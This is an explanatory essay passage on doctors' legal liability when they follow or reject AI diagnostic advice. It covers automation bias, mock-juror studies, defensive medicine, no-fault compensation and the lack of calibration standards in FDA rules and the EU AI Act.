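EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* cites official guidance that the person involved in the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves every recommendation without checking it would not meet this standard.

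Naming automation bias in a law is a modest step, because knowing about the bias does not prevent it. The students in Lyell's study knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong and still followed most of the false alerts. The requirement that overseers have authority and training may matter more, if hospitals also give them time.

### When the doctor rejects correct advice

Courts have rarely ruled on how AI changes a doctor's liability, so researchers have presented invented cases to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used two such cases in a study published in *NEJM AI*. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

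Bettelheim (2026) reports the results in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an article for the news site Axios. When an AI program had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the plaintiff in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and they were also more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate.

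The AI's flag was correct in both cases, as it usually will be in lawsuits over missed diagnoses. Suppose a program flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers clear, and five of those patients have the disease. The radiologist is right to dismiss the other 95 flags, but nobody sues over them. A jury sees only one of the five, so the program looks perceptive and the radiologist looks careless. Jurors who know that 95 of every 100 such flags are false can see why she might have dismissed this one.

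Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real trials, where lawyers and expert witnesses argue at length over what a competent radiologist would have seen. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

### When the doctor follows wrong advice

Doctors are not legally protected just because they follow an AI program's advice. *A New Argument*, by Søren Holm and colleagues, describes a hypothetical junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. The hospital's AI program gives condition A a probability of 76%, condition B 13%, and several others 11% in total. She treats the patient for A, but the patient has one of the unlikely conditions, for which that treatment is very risky.

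By the ordinary standard of negligence, the doctor who followed the program's wrong advice is at fault if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. Holm and his co-authors consider this harsh, because her department told her to use the program, she had good reason to believe it was more accurate than an average cardiologist, and overruling it may have felt like overruling a senior colleague. They think most doctors who rely too much on such advice are not negligent, though a doctor who acts on obviously flawed advice could be.

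They also say the program made an error, which is less clear. If the program is calibrated, 24 of every 100 patients given a 76% probability of A will have something else, and this patient may have been one of them. The doctor's decision should have depended on how dangerous the treatment was for patients without A, and a court that asks only whether the program's first choice was wrong would overlook that danger.

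### Why liability favours agreement

A doctor can lose in court whether she acts on a program's alarm or dismisses it, but dismissing it carries more legal risk. If she orders another scan and it finds nothing, the patient has lost some time and money and is unlikely to sue. If she dismisses an alarm that was right, the record contains evidence against her.

Fear of a lawsuit can lower the level of risk at which a radiologist orders a scan. Suppose she considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. She should then order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 20, or 5%. If fear of a lawsuit makes a missed bleed seem twice as bad to her, her threshold falls to 1 in 39, or 2.6%. She will now scan patients with risks between 2.6% and 5%, although by her own medical judgement they don't need it. Bernstein also worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which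 raises costs and makes patients anxious.

When the AI flags nothing, the effect may be the opposite. Jurors were easier on radiologists when the AI had also missed the abnormality, so a doctor may feel safer not looking further. This could encourage omission errors, though the study did not test it.

Another study by Bernstein's group found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing such a case. A record of her opinion from before she saw the advice might also help, since it would show that she had examined the scan herself.

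In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI or the health systems that adopted it. This protection would reduce the pressure on doctors to accept every alarm, but it might also give them less reason to check the advice.

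Holm and his co-authors prefer no-fault compensation. In New Zealand, patients with an unexpected treatment injury receive payments without having to prove fault, and they can't sue for damages, so doctors there have less legal reason to agree with a machine. Critics usually object that such schemes cost more, because more patients qualify, and remove a deterrent to careless treatment.

### Can the doctor catch the errors?

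There is a good case for making the clinician the final check. She can examine the patient, ask another question and check the chart, which is how a cardiologist corrected the AI in the trial by O'Sullivan and colleagues. The clinician also answers to the patient for the decision, which software cannot do.

But doctors who can review advice may still review it badly, as the overridden kidney warnings in Nanji's second study showed. The FDA accepts that a doctor is unlikely to have time to review urgent advice. For other software, it accepts the developer's expectation that users will have enough time and training. That expectation may be wrong in a crowded clinic, even when no single decision is urgent. The least experienced doctors have the most to gain from advice but are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

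Even an expert with plenty of time cannot check a probability by reviewing one patient. She can confirm that the inputs are correct and the reasons make sense, but not that the probability is right. If a program gives 30 of her patients a 20% risk of a complication when their real risk is 10%, she would expect six complications and typically see three. But she would see three or fewer about one time in eight even if 20% were correct, so a twofold error could go unnoticed for years unless the hospital pools the outcomes of many doctors' patients.

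### No standard for calibration

FDA's guidance, HTI-1 and the AI Act set no standard for calibration. FDA recommends describing the validation studies. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes developers state it in the instructions, but it does not specify the level or require a measure of calibration.

A single pass mark for calibration would be hard to design, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, and a good model can lose its calibration over time or in a new hospital. Regulators could instead require each hospital to compare predictions with outcomes at regular intervals and show clinicians the results. A jury could use the same results to see how often the program's alarms were false.
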